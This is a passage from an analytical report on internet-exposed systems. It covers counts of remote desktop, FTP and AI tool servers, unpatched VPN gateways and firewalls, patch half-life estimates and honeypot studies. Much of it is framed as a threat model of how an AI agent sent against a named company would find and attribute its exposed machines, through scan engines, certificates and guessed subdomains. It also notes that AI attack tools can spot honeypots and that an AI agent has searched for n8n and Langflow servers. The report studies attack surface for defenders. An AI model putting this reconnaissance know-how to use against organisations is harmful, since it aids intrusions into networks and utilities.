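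Forescout assumed that excluding hosting companies would also remove many honeypots, because researchers tend to run decoys on rented servers. It did not inspect individual hosts for signs of being fake. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Internet-Facing VNC Servers Expose ICS/OT* reports that Forescout had determined the majority to be "honeypots, ISPs, and hosting providers", which a reader could easily take to mean that most of the servers are decoys, but Forescout claims only that some are.

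The method also excludes real targets. The small engineering firm with the VPN gateway almost certainly buys its connection from an internet provider, so if its receptionist's computer accepted remote desktop connections, Forescout would have dropped it. The same goes for any company that rents a Windows server in the cloud. The remaining servers mostly belong to organisations large enough to run their own networks. According to ITPro's *Researchers warn millions of RDP and VNC servers are wide open*, retail has 32% of these RDP servers and services 23%, while education has 28% of the VNC servers and services 22%. Rapid7 had noted that shops often leave RDP enabled on their tills for routine maintenance, which may be why retail comes first.

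So 91,000 is closer to a minimum for business machines than to a best estimate. Applying the overall BlueKeep rate to it gives

91,000 × (19,000 ÷ 1,800,000) ≈ 960 servers,

on the untested assumption that large organisations patch as badly as everybody else.

For an agent with one named target, the relevant figure is the share of organisations that expose remote desktop at all. CNews' *У каждой пятой компании в России сервисы баз данных доступны* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives estimates from Bi.Zone, a Russian company that sells attack surface management, a service that tracks what a customer exposes to the internet. Since the start of 2026, Bi.Zone had found remote desktop (RDP) reachable from the internet at 18% of companies, databases at 22%, and SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, at 15%. If companies elsewhere are similar, an agent sent after one particular company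 would find no exposed remote desktop about four times out of five. The companies in Bi.Zone's sample may not be typical even of Russia.

Bi.Zone also counted 90,000 systems with remote access services in the Russian part of the internet between July and September 2026, when a new flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop Services was causing alarm. Like BlueKeep, the flaw lets an attacker run code without any user action. The count covers machines that responded, some of which will have been patched. A single new flaw can make a large group of exposed servers vulnerable overnight, and Forescout's figures predate this one.

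### Why the totals disagree with earlier ones

Rapid7's scanning project found 3,979,356 RDP servers and fewer than 400,000 VNC servers in 2020. Comparing these counts with Forescout's suggests that RDP exposure has more than halved in six years while VNC exposure has quadrupled. The fall in RDP is more believable than the rise in VNC.

Shodan combines about two weeks of observations, keeps many dead records and scans neighbouring ports as well as the usual one, all of which should raise its RDP total. It misses some servers, but Censys staff estimated its coverage of the ten most common ports at 80%, and a shortfall of that size cannot account for two million missing machines. Rapid7 had measured a drop of almost 5% between 2019 and 2020, so the decline had already begun.

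The rise in VNC looks much more doubtful. Forescout places 70% of the VNC servers it counted, about 1.1 million, in China. That leaves fewer than 500,000 elsewhere, not far above Rapid7's worldwide total in 2020, so nearly all the increase is in one country. In 2020 Rapid7 attributed 20,143 VNC servers to China Telecom, one of the providers with the most. Perhaps a supplier in China has since shipped a very popular product with VNC switched on. Or many devices may answer in a way that Shodan mistakes for VNC, as it once mistook ordinary web servers for CODESYS controllers. Finding out would require testing a sample.

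Shadowserver publishes daily totals on a dashboard, but they are not directly comparable with either series. Its RDP scan covers only port 3389, so it misses servers moved to other ports. Its VNC scan covers 14 ports and since May 2025 has marked the servers that require no authentication, according to Shadowserver's *Accessible VNC Report*. The *Dashboard overview* separates what it calls population counts, which include anything that answers, from scans that assess the service in some way. As a non-profit, Shadowserver has less reason than the companies to favour a large number.

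### Services nobody remembers

Remote desktop servers are usually there because someone wants them, but many other exposed services exist only because a supplier switched them on years ago. The best-measured example is FTP, a way of copying files between computers that dates from 1971 and, in its basic version, sends passwords unencrypted. Censys' *FTP Exposure Brief* (2026) counted 5,949,954 hosts running it in April 2026, down from over 10.1 million two years earlier. Censys sells scan data and attack surface management, but a falling count does little to promote them.

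Part of the fall reflects a drop in the total number of hosts Censys could see, from about 268 million to 224 million, or 16%, over the same two years. If FTP had fallen by the same 16%, about 8.4 million hosts would still be running it. Rapid7 also recorded a decline, from more than 20 million FTP servers in an earlier study to just under 13 million in 2020. Rapid7 looked only at port 21, FTP's usual port, while Censys also looks at others, so a like-for-like decline from Rapid7's figures to Censys's would be slightly steeper.

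Censys thinks most of the remaining servers are a by-product of web hosting. cPanel, a popular website control panel, offers two FTP programs as standard, which together account for about 2.8 million of the services. The typical FTP server shares its machine with a website, a mail server and a database, and its owner may never have used it. Microsoft's FTP server is set to "SslRequire" by default, but a fresh installation has no certificate, so it cannot encrypt connections and accepts unencrypted passwords. An administrator who checked only the setting would think passwords were encrypted. Over 150,000 servers respond as a server with this configuration would.

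The six million FTP servers are less useful to an outside attacker than one might expect. Censys saw no sign of encryption on about 2.45 million of them, but this helps only an attacker who can already watch the traffic. To anyone else, an FTP server is mostly another login prompt, and Censys writes that real attackers seldom use FTP.

For about three days in 2011, the official download of vsftpd 2.3.4, an FTP server, contained a backdoor. Anyone who tried to log in with a username containing a smiley face got a command line with full control of the machine. Censys still finds 1,744 hosts running that version. Their banners don't show which came from the tampered download, but a single login attempt on each host would.

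Web servers and business software are similarly neglected. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reports that more than 227,000 of these web servers are so old that their owners cannot buy security updates from Microsoft.

Censys also followed four widely used business products from January 2024 to May 2026, as summarised in Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). In all four, the oldest group of versions kept its share of the total to within about one percentage point. Censys takes these to be abandoned installations that nobody will ever update. Owners who are paying attention can upgrade much faster. In a normal month, 1.9% of hosts running Cleo MFT, a file-transfer product, moved to a newer version. Then CISA listed two of its flaws as under attack and a ransomware gang claimed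 victims, and by January 2025, 63% of the Cleo hosts that were still online had upgraded.

Other forgotten services run on ports where few people look. About 5.3% of FTP services are off the standard ports. Modat (2026), which sells scan data, checked 973,819 services that use RTSP, the protocol behind most security cameras, and found 43.9% of them off the standard port, 554. Only 8,074 of all the services it checked, or 0.8%, showed a picture without a login.

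Some of these odd ports are predictable. All of the roughly 57,000 FTP services on port 10397 belong to one Japanese hosting company, KDDI Web Communications, and nearly all of the 31,500 on port 40029 are on Alibaba's cloud. The prediction systems used by Censys and others find such services by inferring the likely port from the hosting provider.

### Newly exposed AI and automation tools

While FTP is dying out, AI software has been going online quickly. Censys counted 164,088 addresses exposing it in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% in nine months. The totals are somewhat uncertain, since a preview of the same research (Censys, 2026) gave about 183,000 and 294,000, roughly a tenth more for each date. The growth rate barely changed between the two versions, so it is probably more reliable than either total.

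The most common product is n8n, which links other programs so that an event in one sets off an action in another. People increasingly use it to connect AI agents to services such as email and databases. Censys found it on 113,926 hosts. Of the hosts that display a version, 76.1% run one with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher out of 10 for severity.

That percentage is based on version numbers, the method that did so badly in the Delft tests of Shodan. Backporting is probably a smaller problem here, because most people get n8n directly from its developer. But exploiting some of the flaws may require an account on the server, or a feature that the owner never enabled, so the exploitable share is likely well below 76%. An intruder would gain access to more than the n8n server, because n8n stores the passwords and keys for every service it connects to.

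Two smaller products worry Censys more. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, grew by 169% over the nine months. It had 18 published flaws between 2024 and 2026, including several that let an outsider run code without logging in. Four of the 18 are on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models from different companies, grew by 97%. Attackers have been using a flaw in it that works before login and could expose its owner's paid access keys for all of those models. At least one AI agent has searched for n8n and Langflow servers by name.

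OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, spread faster still. The first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys found two exposed panels, and by 7 April it found 85,478, an average increase of about a thousand a day. An agent relying on its training would miss most of these targets, but it could soon find them by searching a scan engine.

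Model servers, which let people run an AI model on their own hardware, are harder to count. The available figures come second-hand from FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. It reports that Trend Micro, a security software company, saw about 230,000 servers apparently hosting Ollama, a popular model server program, between September and December 2025. Trend Micro confirmed about 113,000 of them, or half. In a separate test, 31% of some 5,200 Ollama servers answered a prompt without requiring a login. A stranger who can send prompts to an open server can use the owner's hardware but does not necessarily have a foothold in the owner's network.

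### Working out whose machine it is

A scan produces addresses, and an attacker with a named target needs to know which of them belong to it. An AI agent targeting the engineering firm could start by looking up who registered each address. This works well for universities and large companies that hold their own blocks of addresses, but the firm's address will be registered to its internet provider.

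The agent could then search a scan engine for certificates that contain the firm's domain name. The VPN gateway probably has one, because staff connect to it by name. A remote desktop server probably does not, because Windows normally makes its own certificate for RDP, which may contain only a name like FRONTDESK-2. The agent would find more addresses by looking up likely names under the firm's domain, such as those beginning with "vpn", "mail" or "test". It could also search the text of web pages for the firm's name, which might turn up a login page with the company logo on a server that an outside contractor set up.

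Shadowserver's reports combine several of these clues, naming a host from the domain records for its address or, if there are none, from any domain in its certificate. All of the clues can mislead. Hundreds of unrelated websites may share one address. A supplier may put its own certificate on equipment it installs for customers. When a company gives up a rented cloud server, its domain records sometimes still point to the old address after a stranger has taken it over, and an agent that trusted those records would attack the wrong organisation.

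Matching exposed hosts to their owners works worst for industrial equipment. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services and found roughly 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Many are in pump houses, substations and other unstaffed sites that connect through a mobile modem, so their addresses are registered to the phone company, not the utility. Verizon's mobile network alone has 27.5% of the exposed screens operators use to run machinery.

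(The 134,000 is itself a corrected figure. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reported 138,000 in July, before Censys removed hosts that were probably not real industrial devices.)

This anonymity mostly hurts defenders. Someone who finds an exposed controller and wants to warn its owner may be able to reach only the phone company, which has no control over the device. An attacker targeting a particular water utility also has trouble identifying its controllers. But an attacker who will take any victim does not need to know who owns a controller, and may not need to understand controllers either, since more than 80% of these hosts also run an ordinary service such as a web server.

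On 30 July 2026 CISA warned that attackers were getting into exposed controllers at water and wastewater systems, changing the passwords and disconnecting the devices. Some places had to tell residents to boil their water. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states.

### Assets their owners do not know about

An outside scan cannot show whether an owner has forgotten a machine. Finding out requires comparing the scan with the organisation's own inventory, which mostly happens when a company buys attack surface management. The vendors have the data and a reason to stress how much their customers had missed. The evidence on forgotten machines from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect.

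CISA warned in July that modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors may not appear in any documentation and may fall outside an organisation's routine scans. This explains how a utility can lose track of a device, but CISA did not estimate how often it happens.

The Russian security firm Informzashchita found at least one active firewall rule with no recorded owner in 73% of the company networks it checked, according to CNews' *Каждая восьмая организация сохраняет прямой админ доступ от пользовательских устройств к серверам* (2026). The people who created these rules had left or changed departments, and nobody wanted to risk deleting them. A network counts toward the 73% even if only one rule among hundreds has no owner, and many such rules concern internal traffic only. Still, a temporary opening for a contractor can easily stay in place after everyone who remembers the reason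 for it has gone.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed people who work with industrial systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 44% named internet-reachable devices as a way in for attackers, up from 33% in 2025, and that 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, writes that plant operators used to consider obscure equipment low-risk because nobody was likely to find it by chance, and that AI-enabled scanning has ended that assumption.

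The rise in concern may be justified, but AI is a doubtful explanation for it, because Shodan and ZMap made obscure equipment easy to find more than a decade ago. AI could make more difference after a device is found, if an agent can work out from the manual what an unfamiliar controller does and how to log in to it, but the survey did not measure that.

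## Counts of unpatched VPN gateways, firewalls and other edge appliances

A VPN gateway has to stay on the public internet because staff connect to it from outside the office, so its owner can't switch it off like a forgotten FTP server. Many firewalls double as VPN gateways and must stay exposed too. When a vendor announces a serious flaw in one of these edge appliances, Shadowserver, Censys and others often count the devices that still lack the fix. Their counts are the best public record of how long known flaws stay unpatched.

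### What an intruder gets from a gateway

*September 2025 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Affecting Cisco Software*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, describes breaking into an edge appliance as a direct and often stealthy way into the network. An intruder who controls the engineering firm's gateway can send traffic into the office, as the gateway normally does, and may be able to collect the passwords of staff who log in through it. Owners usually can't install their own monitoring software on an appliance because the maker controls its operating system.

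Owners also depend on the maker for fixes, even to software the maker did not write. The firmware security company Eclypsium looked at 38 advisories from October and November 2026 in which makers of network equipment fixed flaws already under attack. According to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026), 33 of the advisories concerned bundled components such as PHP and OpenSSH. An ordinary server's administrator can update PHP as soon as a fix comes out, but a firewall's owner has to wait for new firmware.

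A flaw in GlobalProtect, the VPN feature of Palo Alto's firewalls, let outsiders open a VPN connection without logging in. The firewalls can accept a cookie stored on the user's computer in place of a fresh login, but they did not properly check that the cookie was genuine. Palo Alto fixed the flaw in May 2026 and at first rated it medium severity. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs have been exploiting Palo Alto GlobalProtect VPN flaw since June* (2026) describes one of the break-ins that Unit 42 investigated. The attackers went from the gateway to vCenter, which managed the company's virtual machines, and switched off security controls on the computers that ran those machines. They then extracted passwords and other credentials from the virtual disk of a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network. Security software inside the domain controller could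 not stop this, because the attackers read the disk from outside it.

### Four disclosures

The table covers four disclosures with published scan counts. Three concern NetScaler, a Citrix appliance that handles staff logins to company applications and distributes traffic among servers. The exposure figures come from Censys and Criminal IP, which also sells scan data, and the counts of vulnerable devices come from Shadowserver. A CVE number is a flaw's entry in the public catalogue.

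| Product and disclosure | Exposed | Judged vulnerable at first | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetScaler, June 2025 (CVE-2025-5777) | 69,237 | 1,289 | 3,312 almost two months after the fix |
| NetScaler, August 2025 (CVE-2025-7775) | – | 28,200 | About 13,000, perhaps a day later |
| Cisco firewalls, September 2025 (CVE-2025-20333 and CVE-2025-20362) | 90,000, for one of two product lines | 48,800 | Over 30,000 in November |
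| NetScaler, September 2026 (CVE-2026-88771 and CVE-2026-88772) | 42,000 | Over 20,000 | – |

#### NetScaler, summer 2025

The June flaw, nicknamed CitrixBleed 2, let an outsider read parts of the appliance's memory, which could include session tokens that prove a user has already logged in. Censys found 69,237 exposed NetScaler appliances and, according to SecurityWeek, confirmed that 130 were affected by this or another recent flaw. Shadowserver counted 1,289 appliances vulnerable to CitrixBleed 2 on 29 June. Censys could infer the version of only a small number of the appliances it found, so some of the remaining 68,000 or so may also have been vulnerable.

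Shadowserver's count of appliances vulnerable to CitrixBleed 2 had risen to 3,312 almost two months after the fix, according to SC Media's *Thousands of Citrix NetScaler instances remain vulnerable to CitrixBleed 2*. For the other flaw, a memory overflow fixed the same month, the count rose from 2,100 to more than 4,100. Both counts should have fallen as owners patched. Few owners would have installed outdated gateways during a wave of attacks, so Shadowserver probably got better at recognising vulnerable appliances. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that attackers can exploit both flaws only on appliances set up as gateways or login servers, so some of those counted may not have been open to attack.

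In August Citrix fixed a third flaw, which attackers were already using to run code on the appliances. Shadowserver (2025) found more than 28,000 unpatched appliances on 26 August, and *Over 28,000 Citrix instances remain exposed to critical RCE flaw CVE-2025-7775* (Paganini, 2025) gives the figure as 28,200. *Citrix NetScaler Zero‑Day Triggers Emergency Patching as Thousands of Devices Remain Exposed*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reports, puts the count at about 13,000 a day later. Shadowserver's first August count was more than 20 times its first CitrixBleed 2 count for the same product two months earlier. Some of that gap is real, since almost nobody has installed a fix on the day it comes out, but a change in what Shadowserver could detect may account for much of it.

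#### Cisco firewalls, September 2025

On 25 September 2025 Cisco disclosed two flaws in its ASA and FTD firewalls that attackers had used to break into several US federal agencies. Four days later Shadowserver found more than 48,800 unpatched addresses, 19,610 of them in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Around 50,000 Cisco firewalls are vulnerable to attack, so patch now*. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2021) describes the daily report that lists these addresses as identifying hosts that "may have a vulnerability", so the count may include some that are not vulnerable.

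Criminal IP's *Cisco ASA Zero-Day* counted 90,000 exposed FTD devices. Shadowserver's count of 48,800 vulnerable devices also includes ASA devices, so dividing it by 90,000 would not give the share of Cisco firewalls that were vulnerable.

By November Shadowserver's count had fallen to a little over 30,000, according to mesazona (2025), a blog that reposts security news. CISA had ordered US federal agencies to secure their Cisco firewalls within 24 hours of the disclosure, and in November it was still telling them to patch fully. The drop is weak evidence about the order's effect, because federal agencies own only some of the American devices and Shadowserver's count is worldwide.

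#### NetScaler, 2026

Citrix disclosed another memory-reading flaw in March 2026 (CVE-2026-3055). Censys' *March 26 Advisory* (2026) counted 173,000 exposed "web properties" running NetScaler, but one appliance can account for many of these because Censys counts each website or login page separately. The flaw affects only appliances set up as SAML identity providers, which confirm users' identities to other applications. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-3055* (2026) adds that the default configuration is not affected, so a count of old versions would include many appliances that an attacker could not exploit this way.

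Six months later Censys reported about 42,000 NetScaler hosts. Its three totals (69,237, then 173,000, then 42,000) aren't directly comparable, because the March figure counts web properties and the September one counts hosts. The searches Censys published in June 2025 also include decoy servers, which its main search in March 2026 leaves out.

The September 2026 flaws were zero-days, which attackers were using before Citrix released a fix. Both let an outsider run code on an unpatched appliance, one in the default configuration and the other only if the owner has enabled DTLS, an encryption protocol. Citrix disclosed them on Sunday 27 September. Two days later, according to Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026), Censys said it could not tell which of the 42,000 hosts it had counted were vulnerable. The security researcher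 Kevin Beaumont had scanned for firmware versions and found fewer than 10% patched.

If Beaumont's rate applied to Censys's hosts, at least 37,800 would have been unpatched. TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts* gives Shadowserver's figure as more than 20,000 "exposed and potentially at risk". Shadowserver may scan fewer ports and addresses than Censys, or list only appliances whose version it can read, which could explain its lower figure.

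### From two counts to a half-life

Two counts of the same vulnerable group give a rough speed of repair. Suppose that owners fix the same fraction of the remaining devices every day. The number left then halves at regular intervals, and after *t* days it is

N*t* = N0 × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*),

where N0 is the first count and *h* is the half-life, the time in which half of the devices drop out. Solving for *h* gives

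*h* = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(N0/N*t*).

For the Cisco firewalls, N0 is 48,800 on 29 September and N*t* is 30,000 at some point in November. Taking the middle of November makes *t* 47 days:

*h* = 47 × 0.693 ÷ ln(48,800 ÷ 30,000) = 32.6 ÷ 0.487 ≈ 67 days.

At that rate, about half of the firewalls that lacked the fix at the end of September would still have lacked it in early December. The half-life would be 47 days if Shadowserver made the second count on 1 November, and 88 days if it made the count on 30 November. Mesazona gives a lower starting figure, just over 45,000 in early October, which would lengthen the half-life a little.

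The assumption that owners keep patching at the same rate is probably too optimistic. Some never update at all, as Censys found with the abandoned installations of four business products described by Help Net Security. If 15,000 of the Cisco firewalls belong to such owners, the other 33,800 fell to 15,000 in the same 47 days, a half-life of about 40 days. Both versions fit the two counts perfectly, but by late March 2026 the constant-rate version predicts about 7,600 unpatched firewalls and the version with abandoned devices about 16,500. The abandoned devices matter most for an AI agent that relies on older published flaws, since those are the ones left for it to find. A third count would help to decide between the two.

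The August 2025 NetScaler counts give a much stranger result. If the number really dropped from 28,200 to 13,000 in a day, the half-life was about 21 hours. Beaumont's scan suggests that this is far too fast. Fewer than 10% of NetScaler appliances had the fix two days after the September 2026 disclosure, and if exactly 10% had it, then

*h* = 2 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 13 days.

With fewer patched, the half-life is longer. That fix came out on a Sunday, so owners probably patched faster during the week, but a gap between 21 hours and 13 days is still hard to explain by patching speed. Particle.news may have the wrong date for the second count. If the count took a week to fall, the half-life would be about six days, which is easier to believe.

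### Why a falling count can mislead

The formula treats every device that leaves the count as repaired, but some have only gone offline. On 26 September 2026, the day before Citrix's announcement, security firms and officials phoned organisations and told them to disconnect their NetScaler servers immediately. A disconnected appliance leaves the count just as a patched one does, but it will be vulnerable again if its owner reconnects it without the update.

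Cisco (2025) reported on 5 November that attackers could use a new form of the attack to make unpatched firewalls restart unexpectedly. Shadowserver's later count is from the same month, so a few of the missing firewalls may have been restarting when Shadowserver scanned them.

The count also falls when owners block Shadowserver's scanners without patching their appliances. If an update or a settings change stops an appliance from revealing its version, scanners that rely on version numbers stop counting it too.

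Some errors make the count too high. A week after the NetScaler zero-days, Citrix announced that attackers were exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-88779. While customers planned their upgrades, Citrix sent out rules that make an appliance reject connections from known malicious addresses. An appliance with these rules still runs the old version, so a version scan would count it as vulnerable. The rules offer only partial protection, because an attacker who rents a new server will have an address not on the list.

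That flaw also restarted the count of unpatched appliances, because it affects some of the versions owners had just upgraded to, if the appliance uses SAML for gateway logins. Help Net Security's *CISA flags new exploited NetScaler flaw as attackers crash appliances (CVE-2026-88779)* (2026) reports that users on Reddit said their appliances began crashing after the earlier upgrade. An organisation that patched promptly on 28 September could be vulnerable again on 4 October without having changed anything, which a half-life calculated for either flaw alone would not show.

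The most serious problem is that a patched device may already have an intruder in it. In some of the September attacks, intruders installed a tool that relayed their traffic into the internal network, along with web shells, which are small hidden programs that run commands sent over the web. Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026) reports that Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of the security company Mandiant, warned that upgrading does not remove the attackers or deal with the credentials they have stolen. With CitrixBleed 2, a stolen session token may keep working after the update until the owner ends all open sessions. The security company ReliaQuest advises GlobalProtect users to end open sessions too.

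If attackers break into the engineering firm's gateway on Monday and the administrator installs the fix on Thursday, Shadowserver's next report would no longer list the gateway, although the attackers could still have a foothold. The half-life therefore measures how quickly a flaw becomes unusable to new attackers, and is a poor guide to how quickly organisations remove attackers who have already broken in.

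### The Cisco devices that seemed to recover

In October 2023 scanners counted hacked devices running IOS XE, the operating system of many Cisco routers and switches. According to Rapid7 (2023), attackers used one flaw in the administrators' web page to create an account, then a second to gain full control and install an implant, a hidden program that carries out their commands. One estimate put the number of exposed devices above 140,000.

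At first the implant responded to anyone who sent it the right web request, so researchers could count compromised devices by sending that request across the internet. Censys' *CVE-2023-20198* reports 34,140 compromised devices in its first count, 41,983 on 18 October and 36,541 a day later. The last two counts give a half-life of five days, which looks like a quick clean-up. Other scans had found as many as 60,000 devices. Vumetric's *Hackers update Cisco IOS XE backdoor to hide infected devices* (2023) reports that the number dropped on 21 October to between 100 and 1,200, depending on the scan.

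The attackers had changed the implant so that it replied only to requests with a particular value in the Authorization header, a field normally used for login details. The security company Fox-IT discovered this and found another way to detect the implant. By Monday it had identified 37,890 devices that were still compromised, according to Help Net Security's *"Disappearing" implants, followed by first fixes for exploited Cisco IOS XE zero-day* (2023). If the number of compromised devices had really been halving every five days, Censys's 36,541 would have fallen to about 21,000 by then. Fox-IT and Censys used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that owners had cleaned up many devices.

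Fox-IT could correct the count because tens of thousands of devices had the same implant, which still had a recognisable feature after the change. Attackers can avoid this by using a different implant on each victim. By 29 September 2026, Beaumont was tracking more than 100 organisations hit by the NetScaler attacks, and he said that each had its own web shell, which only the attacker could find by scanning. A scan for one known web shell would therefore find at most one victim.

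### What no scan can label

A scanner cannot test for an unpublished flaw, so scans find no appliances vulnerable to it even while attackers are using it. Government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its firewalls in May 2025, four months before Shadowserver could begin counting vulnerable ones. Attackers were using one of the two NetScaler zero-days from early September, at least three weeks before scanners could count the appliances vulnerable to it.

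On 24 September an attacker tried to exploit a NetScaler zero-day against a GreyNoise decoy. *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* reports that no detection rule for the flaw existed, but GreyNoise's system labelled the activity malicious within seconds from the visitor's behaviour. The attacker failed to gain a foothold, but GreyNoise recorded the next steps in the attacker's script, including an attempt to hide a web shell behind the address of a fake stylesheet. Decoys can give warning of an unpublished flaw, but they cannot show how many real appliances have it.

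An attacker with an unpublished flaw can start from the count of exposed devices. For the NetScaler flaw that worked in the default configuration, that was most of the 42,000 hosts. Help Net Security's *Too many Cisco ASA firewalls still unsecure despite zero-day attack alerts* (2025) notes that scanning for Cisco's firewalls surged before the company disclosed the attacks. Some of that scanning may have come from attackers listing targets.

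Version scans also miss default passwords. In August 2026 an attacker took data from 996 Zyxel network switches, a model common in small offices, schools and hotels. Help Net Security's *Attacker compromised nearly 1000 Zyxel switches since August (CVE-2026-7273)* (2026) reported that GreyNoise found the factory's default login still in place on 564 of them (57%). The attacker used a flaw that Zyxel had fixed in June. A version scan could have found switches without the fix, but installing it would not have changed their passwords. To find default logins from outside, a scanner would have to try them, which on someone else's equipment means breaking in.

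The 996 Zyxel switches were in 48 countries, so the attacker probably reached many of them through administration pages that their owners had left open to the internet. A scan for such pages can look unnecessary to someone who reads only the flaw's official description, which says that the attacker must be on the switch's local network.

Scanners can't detect whether a login page enforces a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone. The page may prompt for the code only after a correct password, so gateways that require a code and gateways that don't can look the same to a scanner without a password. If a firm exempted one old account from the second factor, an attacker with that account's password could log in to a fully updated gateway.

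A second factor also doesn't help much when a flaw lets the attacker skip the login. Tokens stolen through CitrixBleed 2 belong to users who have already entered their codes. In the GlobalProtect attacks, Unit 42 found that intruders got past the second factor to set up a VPN session, and ReliaQuest warned that the traffic could pass for ordinary remote work. ReliaQuest suggests that owners check their VPN records for computers with names like "kali", a version of Linux popular with hackers. Internet scanners cannot read those records because they are inside the organisation.

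## How fast exposed systems are found and attacked

Researchers measure who connects to an exposed system, and how soon, by putting honeypots online and recording every connection. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly everyone who connects to it is scanning or attacking.

### What a honeypot can measure

*Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) analysed a week of visits in July 2021 to hundreds of honeypots, most of which GreyNoise ran on rented cloud servers. On the SSH and Telnet ports, which are used for remote login, GreyNoise's honeypots imitate a login prompt and save the usernames and passwords visitors try. On other ports, they complete the connection and save the visitor's first message.

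The researchers called a visit malicious only if the visitor tried to log in, get around a login or change something on the machine. By that test, 24% of the traffic to the SSH port and 75% of the messages to the usual web port were not malicious. Counting every visit to a honeypot as an attack therefore overstates the number of attacks considerably.

A single honeypot can also give unrepresentative results. In one Singapore data centre, one of four identical honeypots drew about a thousand times more scanning IP addresses from a particular network than its neighbours did. Thousands of machines in the Tsunami botnet targeted only one address in a block of 256. Attackers also avoid networks where they expect to find nothing. Only 13% of the IP addresses that scanned for SSH on the cloud honeypots also tried any of the 475,000 unused addresses the researchers monitored.

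Honeypots cannot show how often attackers break into real organisations, because they don't measure how often an attempt works on a real machine. If a honeypot records 10,000 password guesses in a week, the engineering firm's gateway may receive just as many, but none of the guesses will work if every account has a long password and a second factor.

Honeypots mostly attract attackers who will take any victim, since someone targeting a particular company has no reason to visit one. Some attackers may also recognise a honeypot and leave. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI attack tool correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% when it did not.

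### Hidden and listed honeypots

Izhikevich and colleagues also tested whether attackers choose targets from scan engines. They set up honeypots on Stanford's network that imitated a web server, SSH and Telnet, and divided them into three groups:

- Eight were on addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years. The researchers hid these from Censys and Shodan by blocking the addresses the two engines scan from.
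- Eighteen were on addresses with the same empty history, but here the researchers let one engine find one service. On three of the addresses, for example, Shodan could see SSH and nothing else.
- Seven were on addresses that Censys and Shodan had listed in the past. The researchers hid these during the experiment.

The table shows hourly malicious traffic as a multiple of what the never-listed honeypots received. It excludes visits by Censys and Shodan.

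| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Listed in the past, then hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Malicious traffic increased four- to sixfold for web services that were listed on Censys or Shodan at the time. The paper's text gives a figure of 7.3 times more for listed services, but its table gives that figure for formerly listed addresses. That figure is also harder to interpret, because the formerly listed addresses had spent at least two years scanning the whole internet for research. Many people would have seen them in their own logs, so attackers may not have learned about them only from a scan engine.

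Each figure for a listed service comes from only three addresses, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Total traffic to the Telnet honeypots listed on Censys rose 72.6-fold while malicious traffic rose only 1.6-fold, a gap that a single botnet repeatedly targeting one address could produce.

The visitors' behaviour is better evidence that attackers use the engines as target lists. Traffic to listed honeypots tended to come in short bursts, as expected if attackers looked up an address and tried it once. Attackers also tried three times as many different passwords on listed SSH services as on unlisted ones. Scanners on three networks instead avoided every web honeypot listed on Censys and probed the unlisted ones. They still probed formerly listed addresses, so they were probably using Censys's current data.

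A web service that draws four times as much malicious traffic when Censys lists it still draws a quarter of that traffic when hidden, from attackers who scan for themselves or use another search engine. Only Censys and Shodan were blocked, so FOFA and ZoomEye could still have listed the "hidden" honeypots.

### Twenty-one addresses and half the traffic

Between 5 and 7 April 2026, according to GreyNoise (2026), 21 addresses produced 49.7% of the world's scanning sessions for remote desktop over 48 hours. On 7 April alone they produced 1,856,167 of 2,753,274 sessions, or 67.4%. These are shares of the traffic that reached GreyNoise's sensors, which may not match the internet as a whole. Over the 48 hours, the other half of the sessions came from 3,644 addresses. The averages are far apart:

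- The 21 addresses: 1,834,859 ÷ 21 ≈ 87,400 sessions each.
- The other 3,644: about 1,857,000 ÷ 3,644 ≈ 510 sessions each.

These 21 addresses doubled the number of remote desktop scanning sessions but increased the number of scanning addresses by only 0.6%, and neither figure measures the number of attackers. The 21 addresses belong to one hosting company and target the same unusual ports, and several share a technical fingerprint, so one operator probably controls them all. GreyNoise does not name anyone, and notes that separate people using the same tool with default settings could leave the same fingerprint. Address counts can also overstate the number of attackers, because one person who rents a botnet can show up as thousands of addresses.

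Large bursts also distort comparisons. Romania's share of remote desktop scanning fell from 29.9% to 15.8% that week, even though its number of sessions rose by about 8%. The 21 addresses made only 1,795 sessions on 8 April and none on 9 April, so a honeypot study run one week later would have recorded much less scanning.

Addresses on this network scanned far more often than they tried to get in, with about 32 scanning sessions for every session of password guessing.

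Activity against other targets can also come mostly from a few attackers. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions aimed at Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, and 88% of them belonged to a single 11-day campaign. The small number of attackers should not reassure owners much, because one computer running ZMap can find nearly every exposed remote desktop that does not block it.

### From disclosure to the first attack

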